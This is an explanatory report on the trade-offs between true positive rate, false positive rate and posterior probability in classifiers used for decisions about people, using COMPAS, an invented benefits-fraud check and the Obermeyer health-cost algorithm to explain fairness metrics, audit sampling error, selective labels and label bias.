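# Trade-offs between true positive rate, false positive rate and posterior probability in classifiers used for decisions about people

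## Scores, thresholds, error rates and base rates

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts cases, often people, into two classes. A benefits office may use one to pick claims for investigation, a lender to refuse applicants, a court to judge which defendants are likely to reoffend, and a clinic to find patients who need a further test. Unless its predictions are perfect, the classifier flags some people wrongly and misses others it should have flagged. The organisation that runs it can make it stricter or more lenient, which reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information about the people being classified.

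The trade-off is harder to judge when the predicted outcome is more common in one group than in another. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that gives criminal defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had been nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. Northpointe answered that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for black and white defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both patterns in the same records, in which 51% of black and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. She showed that, with such a gap, ratings that are correct equally often for both groups must produce some difference in error rates between them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs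 in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves.

Inconsistent vocabulary causes part of the trouble in such disputes. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The definitions therefore need some care, and it helps readers of audits to know the alternative names.

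### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers work in two steps. First, a model gives each person a score that rises with the estimated chance that the person is a positive case. A positive case is someone for whom the predicted outcome is true, such as a person who will default, has the disease or committed the fraud. Everyone else is a negative case. The system then flags anyone whose score is at or above a threshold. The score doesn't have to come from machine learning. A classifier could use body mass index as the score and flag people above 30 as at risk of diabetes, though the textbook chapter *Classification*, which uses this example, warns that it would not be very accurate.

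The best threshold depends on how harmful wrong flags and missed cases are. If they are equally harmful, and the score is the true probability given everything known about the person, a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors. If wrong flags are worse, the threshold should be higher. Often, though, capacity determines the threshold and nobody weighs these harms. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source toolkit for auditing classifiers, describes a project in a large American city that could offer preventive help to 150 people out of roughly 400,000 who had repeated contact with the criminal justice system. The project ranked everyone by risk and took the top 150, so the threshold was the 150th person's score.

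Sources differ on whether to flag a score equal to the threshold. Chouldechova flags only scores strictly above it, while the course notes *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* also include scores equal to it, as this report does. The choice hardly matters for a fine-grained score, but when a score takes only a few values, it can change whether hundreds of people are flagged.

### The four outcomes and the rates

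Crossing the truth with the decision gives four outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Negative case | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

Every rate in common use is a share of some row, some column or the whole table.

| Quantity | What it is | Formula | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | Share of a group who are positive cases | (TP + FN) / everyone | Prevalence |
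| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of positive cases whom the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | Sensitivity, recall |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of negative cases whom the system flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1 − specificity |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who are positive cases | TP / (TP + FP) | Precision |
| False omission rate (FOR) | Share of people not flagged who are positive cases | FN / (FN + TN) | 1 − negative predictive value |

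The false negative rate (1 − TPR) and the false discovery rate (1 − PPV) are also often used.

TPR is the probability that someone who committed fraud is flagged, and FPR is the same probability for someone who did not. PPV is the probability that someone who was flagged committed fraud, and FOR is the same probability for someone who was not flagged. People often confuse the probability of a flag given fraud with the probability of fraud given a flag, and the two can be very different. In the city project, 73% of the 150 people ranked highest by the chosen model were positive cases, compared with 4.4% in a random draw, so the PPV was high. But 4.4% of 400,000 is about 17,600 people, so with only 150 places the TPR was below 1%, and it would have been even with a perfect model.

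A decision rule's operating point is the pair of TPR and FPR it produces. A rule has one operating point for the whole population and one for each group, and the groups' points can differ even when everyone faces the same threshold.

### A fraud check with two groups

In an invented example, a benefits office runs a fraud check on 2,000 claimants, 1,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. The check gives each claimant one of five scores. A positive case is a claimant who committed fraud.

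| Score | Group A: people | Group A: positive cases | Group B: people | Group B: positive cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 450 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 60 | 300 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 180 | 50 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 300 |

The base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. The scores are calibrated within groups, which means a fraction s of the people with a score of s in each group are positive cases. For example, 140 of the 200 people in group A with a score of 0.7 committed fraud, as did 70 of the 100 people in group B with that score.

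This strict definition comes from Kleinberg and colleagues. Chouldechova's looser definition requires only that people with the same score turn out to be positive cases equally often in both groups, and that frequency need not match the score. A COMPAS score of 7 is not a probability, so only the looser definition can apply to it. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) note in *Fairness Metrics* that the definitions differ in how scores are labelled, since a score that meets the looser definition also meets the strict one once each value is replaced by the frequency of positive cases among the people who received it.

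Elzayn and Goldin (2026) point out in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that if calibration fails, two people with the same predicted risk face different true risks depending on their group, and decisions based on the score are systematically less justified for one of the groups. An official who noticed this would also have a reason to treat the same score differently in the two groups. However, calibration does not guarantee that a score is useful. If an office gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.3, their groups' base rates, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag all of group A and nobody in group B.

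With the actual scores, a threshold of 0.5 gives this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 420 | 165 |
| False positives | 180 | 85 |
| False negatives | 80 | 135 |
| True negatives | 320 | 615 |
| Share flagged | 60% | 25% |
| TPR | 84% | 55% |
| FPR | 36% | 12.1% |
| PPV | 70% | 66% |
| FOR | 20% | 18% |

The last two rows are similar for the two groups. Of the people flagged, 70% in group A and 66% in group B committed fraud. Of the people the office does not investigate, about one in five committed fraud in either group. The TPR and FPR rows differ much more. An honest claimant in group A is about three times as likely to face an investigation as an honest claimant in group B. A fraudster in group B has a 45% chance of avoiding investigation, compared with 16% in group A.

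Both groups face the same threshold, and a given score means the same thing in each. Their error rates differ because their scores are distributed differently. More than half of group B's honest claimants (405 of 700) have the lowest score, compared with 180 of 500 in group A, so a threshold in the middle of the scale flags a smaller share of B's honest claimants. It also misses more of B's fraudsters, because 135 of the 300 have scores of 0.1 or 0.3. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, some gap of this kind must appear somewhere.

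The phrase "share of false alarms" can mean two different things. False positives make up 36% of honest claimants in group A and 12.1% in group B, but 30% of flags in group A and 34% in group B. A press release could therefore accurately say that either group has the higher share of false alarms, depending on which measure it used.

Lowering the threshold flags more people in both groups, which raises each group's TPR and FPR. Plotting these rates at every threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical, gives each group a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. At a threshold of 0.5, group A has an FPR of 36% and a TPR of 84%. Group B has an FPR of 12.1% and a TPR of 55%, which puts it much nearer the bottom-left corner, where the system flags nobody. A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case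 has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

### Two posterior probabilities

A posterior probability is the probability that something is true given some evidence. Before the fraud check, the best estimate for a member of group B is the base rate, 30%. After the check, there are two possible estimates, each based on different evidence.

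If the evidence is a calibrated score, the posterior probability equals the score. A claimant in group B with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being a positive case. If the evidence is only that the system flagged the claimant, the posterior probability is the PPV of 66%, which is calculated over everyone scoring 0.5 or higher. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) informally describes PPV as how much meaning a predicted yes can carry.

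The two are linked by an average. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, write the PPV of any rule based on calibrated scores as the mean score of the people it flags. For the fraud check:

- Group A: (200 × 0.5 + 200 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.9) / 600 = 420 / 600 = 70%
- Group B: (100 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.7 + 50 × 0.9) / 250 = 165 / 250 = 66%

FOR is the same average taken over the people whom the system did not flag.

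The four-point gap in PPV arises because 40% of group B's flagged people have a score of 0.5, near the threshold, compared with a third in group A. Claimants with the same score are equally likely to be positive cases in both groups, with an even chance at 0.5. Garg and colleagues show a wider gap with two groups of 100 loan applicants who have the same three possible scores. A single threshold selects 60 people from each group, of whom 40 have the top score and 20 the middle one in the first group, compared with 20 and 40 in the second. People with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, yet PPV is 67% in the first and 58% in the second. Benger and Ligett say that one threshold on perfectly calibrated scores will generally leave PPV and FOR unequal across groups.

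The distinction matters in practice because applying a threshold discards information. An investigator who receives a list of flagged names without scores can only apply the 70% figure to everyone on it from group A, although the right figure is 50% for a third of them and 90% for another third. An office that wants its staff to act on the strength of the evidence in each case has to give them the score as well as the flag. The score is also an average, taken over everyone with the same recorded features. In the set-up used by Kleinberg and colleagues, people with identical recorded features may differ in fact, but no procedure that works from those features can detect the difference.

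### Flags that bring a burden and flags that bring a benefit

This arithmetic is the same whether a flag is good or bad for the person who gets it. In the fraud check it is bad, because a flag leads to an investigation. The people with the clearest complaint are the honest claimants who are flagged, 180 in group A and 85 in group B.

Suppose instead that the same scores, with the same counts, predicted which tenants would lose their homes, and that flagged tenants were offered help with the rent. A false positive would then be someone who gets help they didn't need. The errors would harm the tenants who needed help but weren't offered it, who make up 16% of those at risk in group A and 45% in group B. The same numbers that put group A at a disadvantage in the fraud check would therefore put group B at a disadvantage in the rent scheme.

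Saleiro and colleagues base their audit advice on this contrast. For interventions that punish, they look first at false positives, through FPR or the false discovery rate. For interventions that help, they look at the people missed, through the false negative rate or FOR. In the city project with 150 places, the flag brought help, and they chose FOR because the false negative rate is not very informative when there are so few places. FOR was 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for white people. *Case Study* (2020), on preventing repeat misdemeanours through social services, observes that the debate over recidivism scores has mostly concerned punitive uses such as refusing bail. The same sort of prediction can decide who gets a social worker, and the concern is then about who is left out. Chouldechova likewise notes that her analysis covers only settings where a high-risk label brings a stricter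 penalty. American federal courts use another score, the PCRA, to guide efforts to reduce risk.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives examples of unequal true positive rates and unequal false positive rates. One is a diagnostic model that finds 90% of the sick people in one group and 60% in another, so the share left undiagnosed is four times as large in the second group. The other is a criminal risk tool that wrongly flags 10% of one group's non-reoffenders and 30% of another's, which penalizes low-risk people in the second group more often.

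Some flags can both help and harm the people they pick out. When Saleiro and colleagues audited a system that selected police officers for extra training or counselling, they checked for both officers wrongly flagged and officers missed. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will finish their programmes. It describes a composite student who is managing well but is flagged for support largely because of her postcode, funding and parents' education. She takes the offer of help as a judgement that she does not belong, and the offer also uses up a place with an adviser.

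Their paper's error rates are also easy to misread, because a "positive" is a student whom the model predicts will succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student who appears on no adviser's list, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. In lending, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) treats repaying a loan as the positive outcome, whereas a bank's risk department may well treat default as the positive one. Switching the labels changes which rate is called the true positive rate (TPR). In the fraud check, with fraud as the positive outcome, the TPR was 84% for group A and 55% for group B. If "honest" were the positive outcome and "cleared" the positive decision, the same decisions would give group A a TPR of 320 / 500, or 64%, and group B a higher one of 615 / 700, or 87.9%. A claim that two groups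 have equal true positive rates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a positive.

### Names for the fairness measures

Each standard measure requires one or two of these quantities to be equal across groups. The results below are for the running example, with fraud as the positive outcome and a threshold of 0.5.

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
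| Calibration within groups | Each score s means a fraction s of positive cases | Holds | Holds |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 84% | 55% |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR | 84% and 36% | 55% and 12.1% |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 70% | 66% |
| Equal PPV and FOR | PPV and FOR | 70% and 20% | 66% and 18% |
| Selection-rate parity | Share flagged | 60% | 25% |

Calibration is a property of the scores, so changing the threshold does not affect it. The other five rows describe decisions, and the office could change every figure in them by choosing a different threshold.

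Hardt and colleagues introduced the terms "equalised odds" and "equal opportunity"; Chouldechova calls the first "error rate balance". Selection-rate parity is called "demographic parity" or "statistical parity" in most papers, and it is the only measure in the table that can be computed without knowing who the positive cases were. The definition of "predictive parity" varies. Chouldechova uses it to mean equal PPV, as do Garg and colleagues, but Benger and Ligett use it to mean both equal PPV and equal FOR, so a system can meet the first definition and fail the second.

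## Measuring the rates for each group

In the fraud check, the office knew which of the 2,000 claimants had committed fraud. In practice, someone has to estimate the rates from a sample of people and an imperfect record of what they did. A small sample makes the estimates imprecise, which more data can fix. A faulty record biases them, and more data of the same kind narrows the margin of error without removing the bias.

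An auditor first decides what counts as a positive case and over what period, then draws a random sample of the people subject to the system, excluding anyone whose record helped to build the model. For each group, the auditor counts the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives at the threshold in use, and calculates the rates from these counts. The sample has to be random within each group. If the auditor instead collected 200 known fraudsters and 200 known honest claimants from group B, the TPR and FPR would still be sound, but the base rate would be 50% because the auditor chose equal numbers, and the PPV would be about 82% instead of 66%.

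### Sampling error

Suppose the 2,000 claimants are a random sample from a much larger caseload. For a rate estimated on n people, a rough 95% confidence interval is

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. Here n is the rate's denominator, which can be much smaller than the group. Group B has 1,000 claimants, but its TPR is calculated from the 300 who committed fraud, so its margin is 5.6 points. Its FPR is calculated from the 700 honest claimants and has a margin of 2.4 points. The margin for a gap between two groups' rates is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

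| Rate | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 84% ± 3.2 | 55% ± 5.6 | 29 ± 6.5 |
| FPR | 36% ± 4.2 | 12.1% ± 2.4 | 23.9 ± 4.9 |
| PPV | 70% ± 3.7 | 66% ± 5.9 | 4 ± 6.9 |
| Base rate | 50% ± 3.1 | 30% ± 2.8 | 20 ± 4.2 |

The gaps in TPR and FPR are far larger than their margins of error, but the gap in PPV is smaller than its margin. The sample is therefore compatible with anything from a PPV 11 points higher in group A to one 3 points higher in group B.

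Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for how many people an audit needs. At the usual settings (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), the total is

n = (2.8 × (σA + σB) / gap)²

where σ measures how much the rate varies in each group. For TPR, σ² is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the base rate, so a TPR is expensive to measure where positive cases are rare. Applied to the fraud check, the formula gives about 190 claimants for the 29-point gap in TPR and about 11,600 for the four-point gap in PPV. Both totals assume that the auditor takes more than 60% of the sample from group B, where the rates vary more. On a model that predicts income, Singh and colleagues found that an audit of TPR needed about 1.6 times as many people as an audit of selection rates.

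The simple interval fails when n is small or the rate is near 0 or 100%. If a system flags 19 of 20 positive cases, the interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The guide *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which always stays between 0 and 100%. With z = 1.96, it is

(rate + z²/2n ± z × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. In larger samples, it differs little from the simple interval. In an example with 300 positive cases from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the simple interval is 84.3% to 91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8% to 91.2%.

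A small sample may contain no errors even when the error rate is substantial. If a system flags none of 30 honest claimants, its FPR could still be close to 10%, because a system with that FPR would flag nobody in about 4% of such samples. When an audit finds no errors in n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n, so an auditor who finds no errors needs about 300 negative cases to show that the FPR is below 1%.

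All these intervals describe one fixed model. Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker (2026) point out in *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* that such intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the model's training data. An office that retrains its model every few months also faces that uncertainty, because the next version could have different gaps even if the caseload stayed the same.

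### Small groups and repeated records

Margins of error widen quickly when an auditor examines combinations of characteristics, such as women under 25 in group B. If there are 40 such women and they have group B's base rate, 12 of them committed fraud. If the system flags 7 of the 12, the TPR is 58%, with a Wilson interval of 32% to 81%. This interval is consistent with the TPR of almost any other group in the sample.

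Many audits treat any gap above a fixed size as a problem, without testing whether it could be due to chance. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) applied a 10-point cut-off to gaps in selection rates, using the COMPAS records and a census dataset and retraining a model on 20 random splits of each. For one small subgroup of defendants, the gap exceeded the cut-off in about half the splits, while their statistical test gave the same result in all of them. In the census data, the cut-off also missed a gap for a large subgroup that was below 10 points but too large to be due to chance.

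They also work out when a group is too small to show a statistically significant disparity. If 30% of the population receive an unfavourable decision, a group of 10 needs at least 6 such decisions before the difference is significant. If 90% receive one, even a group of 34 who are all refused isn't enough, because that would happen by chance nearly 3% of the time. Selection rates alone therefore can't show whether a system discriminates against a group of that size.

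An audit therefore needs a third verdict, besides pass and fail, for cases the data cannot settle. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing clinical systems before use, adds "inconclusive", which was the result for a health survey of 4,096 people. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a subgroup only if it has at least 100 records and, for a yes-or-no outcome, at least 10 expected positive and 10 expected negative cases. It lists the rest as untested. An audit of many subgroups should also widen its intervals, since twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average when every true gap is zero.

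The burden of proof also matters here. Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor test whether a system is unfair, while an internal audit might have to show that it is fair. An office with very little data will usually pass the outside auditor's test. An office that has to show that gaps are small has a reason to collect more data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) reports an experiment in which fairness measures built from hypothesis tests rewarded gathering more data.

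Repeated records of one person make a sample look larger than it is. If group B's 300 positive cases were really 150 people with two claims each, and both claims always had the same result, the margin of error on the TPR would be 8 percentage points instead of 5.6. The usual remedy is to draw people at random with replacement, keep all of each person's records together, recalculate the rate, and repeat this thousands of times to get an interval from the spread of the results. The same problem arises with patients from one hospital or claimants handled by one investigator. Modenesi and colleagues ran simulations with 150 groups of related records and no real error. Although their audit allowed for the dependence, it raised a false alarm in 9.1% of runs, against a target of 5%. When they audited a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, they couldn't compare Hispanic and white patients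 because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

### Missing or guessed group membership

Many organisations don't record race or ethnicity, or record it for only some people. Leaving out people whose group is unknown is safe only if they resemble those whose group is known. If claimants who distrust the office decline to answer, and investigators treat them differently, the measured rates hold only for the people who answered.

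The common alternative is to guess group membership from names and addresses. Suppose this puts a random 20% of each group in the other one. Group B's measured TPR then rises from 55% to 64%, because the group now includes 100 fraudsters from group A, while group A's falls from 84% to 80%. The gap shrinks from 29 points to 17. Random mistakes like these make two groups look more alike, so an audit that still finds a large gap has probably understated it.

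Mistakes in guessing people's groups are seldom random. A method that relies on addresses will tend to misclassify members of group B who live in mostly group A areas. Those people may also have unusual scores or outcomes, which can make the measured gap between groups too large or too small. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies this problem using SCORE, a tool for predicting osteoporosis, applied to women enrolled in Medicare. When errors in guessed race were unrelated to the tool's performance, some differences in FPR between groups remained even if the guesses were poor. When the two were correlated, the range of possible FPRs became much wider. An auditor who can ask a few hundred randomly chosen people which group they belong to can check how the guesses fail instead of relying on assumptions.

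### Outcomes that nobody sees

So far, the true outcomes have been known for everyone in the sample. Often they are known only for people who received a particular decision, a problem called selective labels. A lender sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court sees whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers have long known the same problem as verification bias. Doctors establish who has a disease only among patients they send for a definitive test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing.

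The rates an auditor can still measure depend on which decision reveals the outcome. If the benefits office investigates everyone it flags and nobody else, it can calculate its PPV but not its FOR. The reverse is true of a lender that refuses everyone it flags as likely to default. Neither can calculate its TPR, FPR or base rate, because all three require the missing outcomes. The difference between groups in the share flagged may therefore be the only gap that such an organisation can report with confidence.

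*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to calculate the rates only on people whose outcomes are known. To see why in the running example, suppose the same scores and counts predicted default, and an earlier policy had refused everyone who scored 0.7 or more. The lender now wants to test a threshold of 0.5 but has outcomes only for people who scored 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5.

| | Group A, borrowers only | Group A, all applicants | Group B, borrowers only | Group B, all applicants |
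|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 56% | 84% | 27% | 55% |
| FPR | 24% | 36% | 7.5% | 12.1% |
| PPV | 50% | 70% | 50% | 66% |

Every figure for borrowers is too low. The PPVs are also equal, so the lender could wrongly claim that its new rule achieves predictive parity.

Reweighting the borrowers to resemble all applicants won't fix this, because no borrower in the example has a score of 0.7 or 0.9, so there is nobody at those scores whose weight the lender could increase. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. Some missing outcomes are only hidden, such as whether a claimant whom nobody investigated committed fraud, while others never happened. A person who never got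 a loan neither repaid nor defaulted, so the lender can only ask what would have happened.

### Outcomes that stand for something else

Even complete records can have label bias, which means that they measure something other than the outcome of interest. Police data, for example, record arrests, which depend on where officers patrol as well as on who commits offences. A model that predicts arrests accurately may therefore predict offending badly, and worse for some groups than for others.

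The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients of a large academic hospital in 2013–2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs in the coming year, as a stand-in for medical need, and did not use race.

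The scores predicted costs about equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the scores were not equally accurate for illness, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia showed the same pattern. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers linked to barriers to care and to how patients and doctors interact. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This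 raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained new models on the same inputs, changing only the outcome to be predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A trial version that predicted a mix of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

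Modenesi and colleagues later audited the score on synthetic records that the original researchers had released, after converting it into a predicted number of conditions. On average, the predictions were nearly correct (1.35 conditions, against 1.36 observed). But they were 0.78 too low for the sickest third of the records, those with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for the rest. That third held 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients'. Within it, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. The racial gap therefore arose both because Black patients were more often in this third and because the score underestimated their conditions by more within it. The data are synthetic, so the sizes of these errors may differ for the real patients.

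*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found in the same data that the errors in using cost to measure illness differed between patients in the programme and those outside it. Enrolling patients probably changed how well cost measured their illness, because closer supervision led to more treatment and so to higher costs.

### Positive cases that go unrecorded

The fraud check shows how a faulty record distorts each rate. Suppose the office records all fraud in group A but only 70% of the fraud in group B, whatever the claimant's score, and counts the other 30% of B's fraudsters as honest. The system still flags 250 people in group B, but on average the office records only 115.5 of the 165 true positives as fraud.

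| Group B | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 21% |
| TPR | 55% | 55% |
| FPR | 12.1% | 17% |
| PPV | 66% | 46% |
| FOR | 18% | 12.6% |

The TPR stays at 55% among the remaining 210 fraudsters because the missing ones are a random 30% of those flagged and a random 30% of those not flagged. PPV, FOR and the base rate each fall to 70% of their true values. The FPR rises to 134.5 of 790 because 49.5 correctly flagged fraudsters now count as honest people flagged by mistake.

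An auditor who trusted these figures would conclude that flagged people are much less likely to have committed fraud in group B (46%) than in group A (70%), and might raise group B's threshold. But the true gap is only four points, and raising the threshold would let more of B's fraudsters through. The scores would also seem badly calibrated, since only 63% of the people in group B with a score of 0.9 would appear to have committed fraud. The auditor could not detect the mistake from the office's own records, because a group whose fraud often goes unrecorded looks the same there as a group that commits less fraud and has a poorly calibrated score.

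The TPR loses this protection when the chance of fraud being recorded depends on the flag, as it usually does because investigators find more fraud where they look. Suppose the office uncovers all fraud among flagged claimants but only 20% of the fraud among the others, in both groups. Group B's measured TPR is then 165 / 192, or 86%, and group A's is 96%. The measured gap is 10 points, but the true gap is 29. If the office instead counted all unflagged claimants as honest, both groups would have a measured TPR of 100%, and the system would seem to satisfy equal opportunity.

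The error can also be in the opposite direction. In the rent scheme, flagged tenants who keep their homes because the help worked are counted as false positives, which lowers the measured PPV and TPR. Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect of the care programme on the health measures they used, because such an effect would have made it hard to judge the score by those measures.

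### Bounds, random checks and better outcomes

An auditor who is missing some outcomes can start by working out which rates are possible. Suppose the office knows the outcomes of everyone it flagged and of nobody else. Group B's 750 unflagged claimants could all be fraudsters or all be honest, so its TPR could be anywhere from 18% to 100%. This range narrows considerably under the mild assumption that the score ranks people correctly. Claimants below the threshold are then no more likely to have committed fraud than those just above it, half of whom did, so at most 375 of the 750 are fraudsters.

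| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible TPR | 68% to 100% | 31% to 100% |
| Possible FPR | 31% to 47% | 10% to 18% |

Sampling error aside, the ranges for FPR don't overlap, so the auditor can conclude that honest claimants in group A are investigated more often, without knowing the outcome for any claimant who was not flagged. The ranges for TPR overlap almost entirely, so the auditor can't tell whether TPR differs between the groups.

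Auditors can also use bounds when records are biased. If the measured PPVs are 70% for group A and 46% for group B, an auditor can calculate how incomplete group B's record would have to be to explain the difference. If the office records all fraud in group A, it would have to miss about a third of the fraud in group B. People who know the work can discuss whether it misses that much, and the auditor can compare that figure with other evidence, such as complaints or a past survey.

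To go further, the auditor needs either new data or assumptions about the missing outcomes. A lender can use the records of similar borrowers to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) uses predictions of this kind and stresses that the data do not determine the error rates without some further assumption. The usual assumption is that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as borrowers with the same recorded features. This assumption fails if loan officers refused people because of something they noticed in an interview. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead uses disagreements between decision-makers. If cases are assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less by chance, the lenient judges release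 some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and the outcomes for those defendants can be observed. This method provides no information about defendants whom every judge would detain.

Random checks need the fewest assumptions. If the office investigates 100 of group B's 750 unflagged claimants, chosen at random, it should find about 18 fraudsters. That gives a FOR of 18%, with a Wilson interval of 12% to 27%, which narrows the possible TPR to between 45% and 65% and the FPR to between 11% and 13%. Each of these cases represents 7.5 people, so the office should keep them separate or weight them accordingly. However, most of the claimants chosen will be honest people investigated for the sake of measurement. A lender would have to make some loans it expects to lose money on, and a court can hardly release defendants at random. In medicine, the main burden is the time experts spend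 labelling records. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) mentions that labelling one discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often involves several clinicians. The paper's method combines a few labelled records with many unlabelled ones to get more precise estimates from the same number of labels.

Random checks cannot correct label bias if the investigators record the same flawed outcome. An audit of the health algorithm against costs would have found nothing wrong, however many patients it covered, and Modenesi and colleagues warn that their own method has the same limitation. The auditor needs an outcome closer to the decision's purpose, such as the chronic conditions and laboratory tests used in the health study. In a later handbook, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Obermeyer and colleagues wrote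 that they had found algorithms that predict the wrong target to be "far more common" than algorithms that predict the right one poorly.

The better outcome need not be available for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared costs and chronic conditions on 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, and reports that this was enough to identify which outcome led to less bias. But *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) cautions that a model can treat groups alike on the number of chronic conditions and still be biased on other aspects of health, and proposes combining several measures into an estimate of the underlying illness. When only cost data are available, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that leaving out some predictors can make a score more equitable and better at predicting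 illness, because some predictors mainly help a model predict spending.

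## Converting error rates into posterior probabilities

An audit may report only the TPR and FPR, but an investigator with a flagged claimant's file needs the PPV, the posterior probability of fraud given a flag. Calculating the PPV also requires the base rate, because the same TPR and FPR give a high PPV where fraud is common and a low one where it is rare.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The calculation is simplest with odds. The odds of something are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a base rate of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. In a group of N people, p × N are positive cases, and the system flags a share TPR of them. The other (1 − p) × N are negative cases, and the system flags a share FPR of them. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives the odds that a flagged person is a positive case:

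PPV / (1 − PPV) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The factor p / (1 − p) is the prior odds, which describe the group before the check. TPR / FPR is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which measures how much more often the system flags positive cases than negative ones. Dividing the resulting odds by one plus those odds gives the posterior probability.

In group B, the prior odds are 0.43 and the likelihood ratio is 55 / 12.1, or 4.53. A flag raises the odds to 1.94, which is a PPV of 66%. In group A, the prior odds are 1 and the likelihood ratio is 84 / 36, or 2.33, so the PPV is 70%. A flag is much weaker evidence in group A, but the PPV is slightly higher there because the base rate is higher.

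If the office changed its decisions for group A so that both groups had a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 12.1%, the system would satisfy equalised odds, and a flag would multiply the odds of fraud by 4.53 in either group. But group A starts from higher odds, so its PPV would be 4.53 / 5.53, or 82%, against 66% in group B.

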